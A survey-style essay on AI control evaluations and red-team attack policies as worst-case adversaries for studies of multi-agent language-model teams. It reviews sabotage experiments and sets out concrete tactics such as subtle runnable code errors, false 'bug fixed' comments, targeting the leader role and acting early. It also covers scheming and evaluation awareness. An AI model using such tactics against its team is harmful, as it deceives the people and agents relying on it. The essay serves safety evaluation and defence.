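# Red-team attack policies from AI control evaluations as a model for worst-case adversaries in multi-agent studies

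## What a red team adds to a sabotage experiment

A multi-agent system, or team, is a set of language-model agents that exchange messages to do one task. An agent is a language model that can act over many steps, for example by editing files, running code, or handing part of the job to another agent. Developers build teams so that agents can split up work or check one another's answers, but one bad member can mislead the rest. Researchers study this weakness with sabotage experiments, in which they turn one member of a working team against it and compare the team's results with and without the saboteur.

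In a sabotage experiment, the saboteur is usually a prompted adversary, an ordinary model that behaves harmfully only because its prompt tells it to. Nobody knows how close such a saboteur comes to the worst one the team of agents could meet. Control evaluations, which come from a neighbouring line of safety research, measure how much harm an AI could do under given safeguards if it were trying to. In these evaluations the adversary is played by a red team, people or programs whose job is to attack as well as they can. Red teams began in American military simulations during the Cold War, where red stood for the Soviet Union, and security departments later adopted them to look for holes in their own networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming for AI as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and openings for misuse.

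Red-teaming of teams of AI agents is still at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists adversarial testing of several agents working together as a research priority, and describes safety practice for multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research. The agenda came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and officials in Singapore in May 2026.

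### A small loss and its two explanations

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of language models two exercises that psychologists use with human groups. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon; in the other, its yacht has caught fire. In both, it must rank 15 items by their value for survival. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds, and a majority vote over their final answers decided the team's ranking. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's position in the team's ranking and in an expert's. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 112 for the expert's ranking in reverse.

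For the sabotage test, Pappu and colleagues gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do worse. The other members received no special information. Results barely suffered across team sizes and mixes of models, and the researchers concluded that the teams were robust. They suspect that members habitually look for middle ground, which weakens any outlying view, whether it comes from a saboteur or from the one agent who knows the answers. Moon exercises in which the team knew who its expert was give some support for this habit, since teams that proposed more compromises tended to fall further short of their expert (a correlation of 0.55). Those teams contained no saboteur, though, so the idea that compromise protects teams from sabotage remains a hypothesis, as the researchers call it.

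The small loss could also be due to an incompetent saboteur, and several features of the set-up suggest this. To save money, the researchers ran all the agents, including the saboteur, on small models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini). The saboteur's ranking was also conspicuous. A subtler saboteur might have argued for two or three believable mistakes, and a team that tends to compromise might have adopted a good part of them. Compromising could therefore help a subtle saboteur even though it limits the damage from a clumsy one. The researchers optimised the prompts that tell a team who its expert is, to give the team every chance to defer, but they don't describe optimising the saboteur's instruction. The yacht exercise, at least, also had only three runs per condition, few enough to hide a moderate effect.

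Other experiments leave the same doubt. In *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026), a study of a new design for agent teams, one of the two attacks consists of telling a single agent to rely stubbornly on its earlier judgments and ignore its neighbours. The new design lost the least accuracy. That result is useful for predicting how the design handles a stubborn agent, but an agent that wanted the team to fail would have no reason to limit itself to stubbornness. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), teams with a hierarchy lost only 5.5% of their performance to faulty agents, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the teams were robust or the sabotage was weak.

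### How a control evaluation casts the adversary

Control evaluations start from an untrusted model, a model that evaluators assume might act against them. They can make this assumption as a precaution, even about a model that has never misbehaved. The red team replaces the untrusted model with an attack policy, which is the complete rule by which the adversary chooses its actions in the test, so the evaluators do not have to wait for the model to do harm or rely on asking it to. They then measure how much harm the attack policy does.

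Evaluators also deliberately give the red team advantages, called affordances. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. The red team can have information about the organisation that the model cannot get. It can use tools the model lacks, such as a search engine, and get help from other AI systems that the evaluators trust. It can also learn from failed attempts and improve its attack, whereas a real model that tried sabotage and failed would probably give itself away.

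The affordances help evaluators make the safety cases that Balesni and colleagues write about. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. It can rely on a red team's failure only if the red team is better at sabotage than the model would be, because the model might succeed where a weaker red team failed. If the red team is better, evaluators can treat its result as a cautious estimate of the risk, since the real model should do no more harm than the red team did.

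The condition is hard to verify. In late 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought it plausible for the reasons just given, but they knew of no reliable way to demonstrate it and doubted whether it could be met for sufficiently capable systems. Models have improved since then, so the margin has probably shrunk. The red team must also want to win. A team working for a company in a hurry to release its product has a reason to stop early, so Balesni and colleagues suggest paying red teams according to the flaws they find, or bringing in outsiders. In the usual sabotage experiment, by contrast, a researcher writes an instruction and nobody has the job of making the saboteur effective.

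### One number, two bounds

The logic is easier to check in symbols. Write D(p) for the expected harm of attack policy p. In a sabotage experiment this is the team's average score with an honest member in a given seat, minus its average score with p in that seat, where the average runs over the tasks and over the randomness in the models. Let P be the set of attack policies that the rules of the test allow. The worst case is then

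D* = max D(p), taken over all p in P.

D* depends on the rules set for the adversary as much as on the search. If the rules allow only one message per round, D* is the worst case under that limit, and loosening the limit can raise D* but not lower it. In the control evaluations that Balesni and colleagues propose, a judge decides whether a suggested attack is fair, which in effect decides what belongs in P. Distributed computing has long used a far wider set, since a Byzantine agent may deviate from the protocol in any way.

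Now let r be the best policy that the red team found. Since r belongs to P, its harm cannot exceed the maximum:

D(r) ≤ D*.

So the red team's result is a lower bound on the worst case, however hard the red team worked. Let a stand for the way a real untrusted model would behave in the same seat. If the real model does no better as a saboteur than the red team did, then

D(a) ≤ D(r) ≤ D*.

The same number, D(r), now bounds the real model's harm, D(a), from above. D(r) ≤ D* holds by the definition of a maximum, but D(a) ≤ D(r) is a claim about the relative skill of a red team and a model, and it needs evidence. A prompted adversary also gives a valid lower bound on D*, but it is much harder to defend the claim that no real agent would do more harm than a model acting on one short instruction.

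*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows how far a lower bound can lie from the truth. The paper studies image classifiers and their defences against small, deliberate changes to the pixels. It defines the true risk by the most damaging change within a fixed distance of the original picture, so testing against any particular attacker gives a lower bound on that risk. An ordinary test on fresh data can come out too high or too low by chance, whereas a test against one chosen attacker is biased towards finding too little harm. The paper calls the difference between the true risk and the measured risk "obscurity", which is D* − D(p) in the notation above.

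Uesato and colleagues then attacked published defences again with stronger search methods. One defence, PixelDefend, had classified 75% of pictures correctly under the attack in its original evaluation, and the new attack pushed it below 10%. Another fell from 75% to zero, and a third from 36% to under 1%. They showed no sizeable drop from 47% for a classifier trained on attacked pictures. The defences had not changed, so most of the reported robustness had been due to the weakness of the original attacks.

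Images favour the attacker because a program can alter pixels thousands of times and get an exact score each time, while a conversation among agents is slow and expensive to repeat. We therefore have no reason to expect drops of the same size in agent teams. But Uesato and colleagues recommend first asking whether a test would find a system's weaknesses if it had any, and that question applies to agent teams too. The survival exercises probably would not find them with a saboteur that defends a reversed list.

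*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same point about AI evaluation in general. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most evaluations err towards underestimating it. Its example is OpenAI's testing in April 2025, which reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive tendency to flatter and agree with users, including some who were harming themselves. Evaluators can reduce this error by, for example, giving the model tools and testing versions that haven't been trained to refuse. However, according to the agenda, no established method gives high confidence about the worst case.

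### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of honest agents scores 80 out of 100 on its tasks. A prompted adversary on the team lowers the score by 5 points. A red team spends some weeks developing attacks for the same role and finds a policy that lowers the score by 18. The true worst case is a drop of 30, but nobody in the example can observe it, and nobody knows how much harm a real untrusted model would do.

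The team looks robust when tested against the prompted adversary alone, scoring 75 points. The red team's result shows that at least 13 of those points came from the saboteur's weakness. Another 12 points of possible harm remain undetected, and more red teaming could uncover some of them. Because the red team keeps the best policy found so far, further search can only raise the lower bound on possible harm, apart from measurement error. The red team must control that error with tasks held out for the final test.

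The team operator's decision depends on how much loss is tolerable. If the limit is 15 points, the prompted adversary's result would lead to approval and the red team's to refusal. The refusal is sound however skilled the red team was, because it found a policy that causes an 18-point loss. If the limit is 20, the red team's result leads to approval, but the safety of that approval depends on the red team's skill. It is safe if the real model would cause a loss of no more than 18 points. A red team's result can therefore refute a claim of robustness on its own, but it can support one only with the further premise that the red team is at least as skilled at attacking as the real model.

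The real model's harm is unknown and could be anywhere up to 30 points. If it is 10, the red team's estimate of 18 was cautious and the prompted adversary's 5 was too low. If it is 24, both estimates were too low, though 18 is still a correct lower bound on the worst case. If it is zero because the real model has no inclination to sabotage anything, 18 overstates the harm and the operator may pay for unnecessary safeguards. People who run control evaluations accept that risk in order to be cautious.

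### Four parts of the realism gap

The realism gap is the difference between an experiment's adversary, team and task and those of real deployments. It has four parts: the adversary's strength, its motive, the realism of the team and task, and how teammates react and adapt. Affordances directly affect strength. Only concrete cases can show how far a red team helps with the other three, because the inequalities above hold the team and task fixed and assume the adversary wants to do harm.

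Strength is how much harm the adversary can do once it tries, given the team and the rules. In the survival exercises, a red team with affordances could read the other members' instructions, learn how the vote works, and run many practice discussions to see which arguments change the final list. Each of these steps moves D(p) towards D*. With only a short instruction, the model has to work all of this out itself and may do less harm than it could, a failure that evaluators call under-elicitation. Researchers can report strength more plainly than the other parts of the gap, by stating what the adversary knew, how many attempts it had and how much harm each stage of practice added.

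Neither a control evaluation nor a prompted adversary tests motive, meaning whether a real agent would attempt sabotage at all. Balesni and colleagues split the risk from scheming, their word for the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, into a product of three probabilities: that the AI can scheme, that it will if it can, and that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. A control evaluation addresses the last probability and assumes that the AI will try to do harm, while a prompted adversary gets its motive from the prompt. Estimating risk therefore also requires an estimate of the model's propensity, which is how often it misbehaves without being told to. If a model sabotaged one task in a hundred, and each act caused the invented loss of 18 points, the average loss would be 0.18 points per task. This calculation assumes that the agent picks its moments at random,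 but an agent with a purpose might save its sabotage for the tasks that matter most.

Propensity is hard to measure because a model may notice that it is in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when the evaluation firm Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model made so many explicit remarks about being tested that Apollo did not regard its own results as reliable evidence of alignment. A red team avoids part of this difficulty because its attack policy is meant to do harm whether or not it believes the situation is real. The experiment then shows what an adversary could do, but not how often one would appear. A red team that maximises the loss in a team's score may also pursue the wrong goal, since a real agent might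 want something else, such as access to a system, and leave the score alone.

A stronger red team cannot make up for an unrealistic team or task. D* is specific to one experiment, so finding the exact worst case for a four-round discussion about survival items would give neither an upper nor a lower bound for a team that maintains a company's software over several months. The ranking task caps the possible error at 112 and ends when the vote is in. A software team has tools, stored files and outside connections, so a saboteur there has more ways to act and the damage can outlast the task. Evaluation results can depend heavily on such details, which is why the Singapore agenda calls for evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the task, and the assumptions that link observed behaviour to real risk. Balesni and colleagues likewise treat it as a separate assumption that an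 evaluation is a good enough proxy for realistic paths to harm, and giving the red team more practice does not make that assumption more likely to hold.

The harm an attack policy does depends on its teammates. Bengio and colleagues' definition of a multi-agent system includes agents that may adapt to each other's behaviour and goals. D(p) ought therefore to be D(p, t), where t describes how the other members behave. Most experiments fix t by starting each discussion afresh, so a red team that practises a hundred times learns to beat teammates who remember nothing from earlier attempts. In a lasting deployment, the others might begin to discount a member whose advice keeps failing, and a policy that did 18 points of harm on the first day might do 6 after a month (again invented numbers). They might also come to rely on a member that has been right for weeks, and a patient adversary could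 then do more than 18 points of harm. A red team can prepare for either possibility only if its teammates in the experiment can remember earlier discussions.

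## One faulty agent in six teams of language models

The harm a saboteur does to a team depends on the model playing it, the instructions it follows and the role it holds. Jen-tse Huang and colleagues varied all three in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025). The 5.5% loss for hierarchical teams mentioned earlier comes from this paper. In most runs, they made one agent faulty and did not tell the others.

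### Structures, systems and tasks

The structures come from management science. In a linear team, messages travel one way, A→B→C, as when an analyst passes a plan to a coder, who passes code to a tester. In a flat team, members talk in both directions, A↔B↔C, and nobody is in charge. A hierarchical team, A→(B↔C), has one agent above others that also talk among themselves. Huang and colleagues also define the structures as graphs, with a linear team as a single path, a flat team as arrows both ways between every pair of agents, and a hierarchical team as a tree with one root. The tree definition doesn't quite fit, because trees have no loops and B↔C is a loop.

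Two existing systems represent each structure.

| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge |
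| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic |

MetaGPT imitates a software company. In Camel, a second language model plays the "user", giving the assistant instructions and asking for revisions. SPP has a single model play several experts. MAD puts two debaters before a judge, and AgentVerse recruits experts to suit the task.

The teams worked on 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences to translate into English, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers from which to pick the better one. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming. Scores on every task range from 0 to 100. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are both far behind current models.

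### Rewritten profiles and injected errors

AutoTransform, one of the two methods for creating a fault, produces a prompted adversary. A language model reads an agent's profile, the standing instructions that define its role, and identifies the agent's task. It then lists ways of making mistakes that teammates would overlook and writes them into the profile. The agent has to produce the errors itself while appearing to do its job. The rewritten profile gives the saboteur more help than a bare order to make the team fail, but the method has no step for testing and improving a profile.

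AutoInject leaves the agent honest and alters the agent's outgoing messages. Its two settings are Pm, the probability that it alters a given message, and Pe, the share of lines or sentences in that message that it replaces with wrong ones. By default, Pm = 1 and Pe = 0.2, so every message from the faulty agent has errors in about a fifth of its lines. With both settings at 0.2, about one line in 25 would be wrong. AutoInject gives exact control over the amount of error, but it has no goal and can't respond to a teammate's objection.

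The table gives the points that teams lost on average across the tasks, calculated from the scores that Huang and colleagues report.

| Model and method | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 17.38 | 10.44 | 6.43 | 11.42 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 17.35 | 14.12 | 4.88 | 12.12 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 37.10 | 10.60 | 6.96 | 18.22 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 23.04 | 7.01 | 3.78 | 11.28 |
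| Mean | 23.72 | 10.54 | 5.51 | 13.26 |

The abstract gives the means in the bottom row as percentages (5.5%, 10.5% and 23.7%), but they are points on the 100-point scale. The paper's conclusion gives different losses for the hierarchical structure, 12.1% and 9.2%, without explaining the change. These match the two GPT-3.5 results as a share of the original score. A fall of 6.43 points from 53.00 is 12.1%, and a fall of 4.88 is 9.2%. By this measure, hierarchical teams still do best, but their loss looks larger.

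Scores fell most on code, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic (9.9), comparing answers (5.4) and translation (4.7). With GPT-3.5, a single honest agent scored 58.4 on code and an intact team scored 64.7. Teams with a faulty agent scored lower than the single agent, with 44.9 under AutoTransform and 39.2 under AutoInject.

Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of the hierarchical teams to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one. That fits MAD, where the faulty agent is one of two debaters and the judge sees both answers. But in MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, the faulty agent is the only coder, so there is no alternative to its code. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of structure with the effect of having a second agent in the faulty agent's role. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each system also came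 with its own roles and prompts, and they chose two systems per structure to even this out, but two are too few to separate the effect of structure from the other differences.

### How well the prompted saboteur performed

With GPT-3.5, the saboteur did slightly less harm than mechanically inserted errors, 11.42 points against 12.12, even though it could adapt to the conversation. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. As the conversation grew longer, the model stopped following its instruction to make errors and followed teammates' requests to correct its mistakes instead. It also had instructions to be stealthy, which it sometimes followed by making no errors at all.

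The gap is too small to prove much. It comes from the flat teams, and it reverses if we average the losses by task instead of by structure (9.42 for AutoTransform, 9.07 for AutoInject). An appendix has stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines of code, and the agents managed 1.56% on average. When the target was 40%, they managed 9.49%, with single cases ranging from no errors to 90.1%. The agents mostly inserted far fewer errors than instructed, and occasionally far more. This is under-elicitation, since a model that can write code can also write syntax errors.

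They also gave the sabotage profiles to GPT-3.5 agents working alone, where no teammate could undo the damage. The score on code fell from 58.41 to 3.92. The score on translation stayed at 68.42, although injected errors lowered it to 61.08, so the measure does register bad translations. The identical scores may be a copying mistake, and the same method did lower teams' translation scores by about four points. If the scores are correct, the lone saboteur did no measurable damage to the translations. Any experiment of this kind could test the saboteur alone with little extra work. If a saboteur cannot lower its own score, a small loss for the team is weak evidence that the team is robust.

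With GPT-4o the order clearly changed, with AutoTransform causing a loss of 18.22 points and AutoInject 11.28. GPT-3.5 had still written the sabotage profiles, so the instructions were no better than before, but a more capable model carried them out. Its teammates also ran on GPT-4o and should have been better at catching errors. Nearly all the extra harm occurred in linear teams, whose loss rose from 17.38 to 37.10 points, while the other two structures lost at most about half a point more. A team's apparent robustness can therefore disappear when a more capable model plays the saboteur, even if nobody improves the prompt.

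AutoInject was not at full strength either. On code with GPT-3.5, when AutoInject altered every message, raising Pe from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered the average score from 39.15 to 22.75. When it altered only a fifth of the messages, however, raising Pe from 0.4 to 0.6 slightly increased the average, from 53.05 to 53.75, because glaring mistakes led teammates to ask for corrections. Code that ran but computed the wrong thing did more harm than syntax errors, lowering the average to 39.15 rather than 47.78.

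Some injected errors helped, improving the comparison of answers in MAD with GPT-3.5 by up to 12.1%. Huang and colleagues saw two mechanisms. An obvious error can prompt a teammate to ask for a correction, and the corrected version sometimes repairs an older mistake too. A strange answer can also get a repetitive debate moving again. In the notation of the previous section, these faults have a negative D(p). An adversary that is allowed to behave honestly can always hold D(p) at zero, so a fault that improves the result cannot be the worst case.

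A red team would use findings like these to design its attack. It would choose errors that don't stop the code from running, keep them rare enough to escape notice, and drop any that helped the team. It might also add a false reassurance, since Huang and colleagues report that agents in all six systems could accept faulty code when it came with a comment claiming that the bug had been fixed. Huang and colleagues didn't combine these effects into a single attack, so the losses in the table are lower bounds on the worst case.

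### The role that goes wrong

In the main experiments, the faulty agent always did the work itself, such as writing code or solving the problem. In a smaller comparison, the fault was in an agent that hands out the work. Camel scored 62.2 on code with GPT-3.5 when it had no faulty agent, 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty user. MetaGPT scored 50.0 with no faulty agent, 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In both systems, a faulty agent did more damage when it gave the instructions. Huang and colleagues point out that Camel's assistant has the job of following instructions, which makes it bad at recognising harmful ones.

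The comparison may mix up two methods. According to the text, all four scores come from AutoTransform, but those for the assistant and the engineer match the AutoInject scores that the paper reports elsewhere. The differences are also small, at seven or eight programming problems out of 164.

In AgentVerse, one of the hierarchical systems, the team scored 16 on the 50 arithmetic questions when AutoTransform was applied to the solver. Corrupting the critic as well lowered the score to 14, while corrupting the planner along with the solver lowered it to 2, which is one correct answer. With AutoInject the corresponding scores were 20, 14 and 12, so corrupting the planner instead of the critic changed the result by only one question. Injecting errors into a planner's messages apparently does much less damage than giving the planner a harmful aim. Because the planner directs the other agents,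 the hierarchy that protects a team from a bad worker can also make it vulnerable to a bad leader. But Huang and colleagues did not report a run with only the planner corrupted, or one with a corrupt judge in MAD, which would test the hierarchy where it is likely to be weakest.

Letting the adversary choose its role can reverse the ranking of two teams, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each team has four members. The hierarchical team loses 4 points if one of its three workers is faulty and 40 if its leader is, while the flat team loses 15 whichever member is faulty. If an experiment always corrupts a worker, the hierarchical team looks far safer, losing 4 points against 15. If the experiment corrupts a member at random, the hierarchical team still has the smaller expected loss, 13 points against 15. An adversary that can choose its role takes the leader's, and the hierarchical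 team then loses 40 points while the flat team loses 15.

D(p, s) is the harm that attack policy p does in role s. Random placement measures an average of D(p, s) over the roles, which can never exceed the maximum. The gap between them depends on how unequal the roles are, so random placement understates the worst case more for teams with one critical member than for teams whose members matter equally. A ranking of teams by average harm may therefore not hold in the worst case.

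An adversary cannot always choose its role in the team. A developer who buys one agent from an outside supplier knows which role it will fill and should test that role. But Huang and colleagues note that most teams run the same model in every role. If that model is untrusted, the leader and the workers are all suspect, and a test with one faulty agent leaves out much of what could happen.

### Random faults as a test of resilience

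Random placement remains common. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) propose attaching a monitor to each agent and replacing agents that fail. To test this design, they borrow from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a computer system to see whether the rest keeps working. In some runs, each agent has a 30% chance of crashing. In others, each agent independently has a 20% chance of being targeted by an intruder, who tampers with its role description, task instructions or output.

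This is a sensible test for crashes and network failures, because they aren't deliberate. But the intruder is supposed to be malicious, and it still picks its targets at random. If each agent in a team of four has an independent 20% chance of being targeted, the planner and the solver are both hit in 4% of runs, or about 7% of runs with at least one target. An adversary that could reach two agents and knew what happened in AgentVerse would pick that pair every time.

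The same tests included the defence that Huang and colleagues had proposed, in which every agent checks incoming messages for deliberate errors and an extra agent inspects and corrects all traffic. In the original experiment, it recovered 96.4% of the performance that Self-collaboration had lost to a faulty coder. Lee and colleagues tested it on longer programming tasks, using a MetaGPT team running GPT-4.1 mini. On programs with a graphical interface, the team's accuracy was 68% without faults and between 4% and 9% under the three kinds of tampering. We can't attribute the whole drop to the attack, because the model, the tasks and the number of targets had all changed, and Lee and colleagues were comparing the defence with their own. Still, the result means that the 96.4% figure is specific to one saboteur and one team, much as the image classifiers' robustness was specific to the attacks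 their inventors had tried.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of coordination games, also picks its corrupted agents at random and keeps the same ones for the whole run. A program reverses the agent's chosen action, and the model then writes a plausible reason for the reversed action. The public record therefore contains believable lies, but the agent never decides when to lie.

### The moment of the fault

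Timing can matter as much as role. AutoInject with Pm below 1 picks messages at random, though some matter much more than others. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured the difference by losing, delaying or damaging messages at chosen points in a team's work. They ran 100 tasks, including web administration and software repair, on recent models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. The experiment had no malicious agents, so the results describe accidents.

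The sequential team has a planner, a worker, a verifier and an agent that makes the final decision. The flat team adds a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor delegates to the worker, which returns the evidence. Under faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, sequential teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%.

In both studies, the most robust team was one in which an undamaged answer could still reach the agent that decides. In MAD, a hierarchical system, the judge hears a second debater. In the flat team of Zhou and colleagues, the deciding agent receives the worker's evidence by a second route. This explanation fits both rankings, even though the second looks like a reversal of the first and the two studies mean different things by "flat".

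Whether the second route helps depends on when the fault occurs. When a message disappeared as the worker handed over its evidence, the flat team's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of the other two. When the fault came earlier, before the routes divide, the difference was under 0.7 points. An adversary that could choose when to act would act early and remove nearly all of the flat team's advantage. It could learn this timing from a few practice runs. A red team's affordances give it this kind of knowledge, which is missing when faults are selected at random.

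### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the six-system comparison with models released in 2026. Huang and colleagues did test two other models from the period of their study. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, AutoTransform lowered hierarchical teams' scores by 9.2 points, flat teams' by 37.8 and linear teams' by 61.9. With AutoInject the losses were 20.5, 40.2 and 35.1, so flat teams lost more than linear ones. Flat teams also lost more on code with GPT-3.5, where injected errors lowered their scores by about 32 points and linear teams' by about 29. Hierarchical teams held up best each time, so their first place is better supported than the order of the other two, at least when the faulty agent does the actual work.

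The closest recent studies test other systems and other faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to building such systems, reports on one of them, the MAS-FIRE experiments of Jia and colleagues. In those experiments, designs with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse.

Teams built on stronger models were not always more robust. *MESA* (2026) measures how often an attack succeeds by corrupting a single communication channel. In a customer-service scenario, the average success rate ranged from about 35% when agents were arranged in a chain to 10% in a densely connected mesh. These results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that a chain is fragile, but they don't test whether a hierarchy withstands a corrupt leader.

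Later papers still cite the original ranking. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of security in agent systems, presents the resilience of hierarchies as an empirical result and attributes it to managers who buffer their subordinates' errors. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026), a study of misbehaving members in teams that act in real time, also cites the finding that hierarchies lose less accuracy. The survey's explanation assumes an honest manager. The experiment behind the ranking used two older models, placed the faults in workers' roles, and relied on a saboteur that, on GPT-3.5, often did not carry out the sabotage.

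## Debate opponents and agents with hidden aims

A saboteur in a multi-agent debate does much of its harm by arguing, so researchers can strengthen it by helping it argue. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave a saboteur two kinds of help and measured what each one added, a small version of giving a red team affordances. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead wrote four sabotage tactics by hand.

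### A debate with one adversary

In the debates of Amayuelas and colleagues, three copies of one language model independently answer a multiple-choice question. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and can revise its own. After three rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. One of the three is an adversary, prompted to convince the others of an assigned wrong answer and reminded after each round to keep that answer.

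The questions come from four sets: MMLU (57 school and university subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (Supreme Court cases). The researchers drew 100 questions from each set and ran them five times.

The study measured group accuracy, which is the share of questions that the majority vote gets right, and agreement, which is the share of the other members who give the same answer as the adversary. If accuracy falls between the first and last rounds while agreement rises, the adversary is probably persuading its teammates.

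This comparison leaves out the harm done by the adversary's own vote, which is already wrong in the first round. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate how large that harm could be. If three honest members are each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, their majority vote is right on 89.6% of questions. If one member is always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens on 64% of questions. A saboteur that persuades nobody therefore lowers the team's accuracy by 25.6 points. D(p), the total harm of an attack policy, includes both the vote and the persuasion. Teams with an adversary scored between 10 and almost 40 points lower than all-honest teams.

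Averaged over the four question sets, persuasion alone lowered GPT-3.5 teams' scores by about 24 points. Teams of three smaller open models lost between 11 and 19 points. GPT-4o teams lost nothing on average, and Amayuelas and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the most resilient model.

Their full results suggest another explanation. On MMLU, the GPT-4o adversary's instructions always named a wrong answer, but it gave the correct one in 33% of first rounds and 16% of last rounds. An adversary that switches from the correct answer to the wrong one stops agreeing with its honest teammates, which could explain the 10-point fall in agreement without any resistance on their part. The honest members were hardly persuaded, since their accuracy only fell from 85% to 83.5%. We can't tell how they would have done against an adversary that always argued for the wrong answer.

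The same doubt applies to newer models. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, also used a prompted adversary. They measured how often at least one agent ended up wrong on questions that all honest agents had first answered correctly. For GPT-4.1, adding an adversary raised this rate from 0.4% to 7.3% on science questions but only from 8.7% to 9.1% on hard mathematics, so testing on mathematics alone would have made the model look robust. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate on hard mathematics rose from 13.6% to 30.8%.

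In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told three of five agents to push the same wrong answer. The team's answer became wrong on 28.3% of the questions it had previously got right, but only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the correct answer abandoned it. The saboteurs would have won any majority vote, but a language model read the final answers and decided, so their majority counted for less. The low rate of persuasion could mean that the honest agents were stubborn or that the prompted saboteurs argued badly.

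### What better arguments added

To improve the adversary's arguments, Amayuelas and colleagues borrowed best-of-N, a method that *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used to help debaters convince a judge. In each round, the adversary writes several arguments for its wrong answer. A second model, the selector, compares each argument with a dummy reply that merely asserts the correct answer. The argument that the selector is most likely to prefer to the dummy reply goes into the debate. The dummy reply requires an answer key, which is also an affordance because a real saboteur might not have one.

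The other kind of help was background text from web pages about the question. The researchers tested both kinds on TruthfulQA. The table shows how many points the team's accuracy changed between the first and last rounds.

| Model | No help | Best-of-N | Background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −32.4 | −23.3 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −5.0 | +0.5 |

Best-of-N added 6.8 points of harm with GPT-3.5 and 7.6 with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o team had improved during the debate despite the adversary, but it got worse when the adversary used best-of-N. Background text added 2.1 points of harm with GPT-4o and reduced harm by 2.3 points with GPT-3.5. Two points are about ten debates in 500, so both changes could be due to chance. Accurate text about a misconception also tends to support the correct answer, which may be why it did little to help the adversary.

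With GPT-3.5, best-of-N lowered accuracy further, but agreement rose by 30.0 points instead of 40.1. Some honest members may have moved to a wrong answer other than the adversary's. That would be a failure for an adversary that wants the team to choose a particular answer, but not for one that only wants the team to be wrong.

Choosing from more arguments has diminishing returns. If the persuasiveness of a model's arguments is normally distributed, the best of 4 lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 lies 1.77 above it, and the best of 100 only 2.51. These figures assume a perfect selector. If the selector's scores correlate at 0.5 with real persuasiveness, and the two are jointly normal, the gains are half as large. The selector in these debates judged one message against a dummy reply rather than its effect on the actual teammates, so its scores were probably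 an imperfect guide.

A later comparison shows how much harm best-of-N can leave undiscovered. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one adversary in a debate with three honest agents and tested it on 400 questions held out from training. They measured the accuracy of the honest agents' answers, excluding the adversary's vote. Without an attack, accuracy was 68.9%. An untrained model as adversary lowered it to 61.0%, and best-of-N lowered it to 57.8%. An adversary from earlier work, trained by reinforcement learning, lowered it to 42.8%. Ju and colleagues trained their own adversary against a simulation of its teammates, which it also used during the debate to choose among possible messages. This adversary lowered accuracy to 25.4%.

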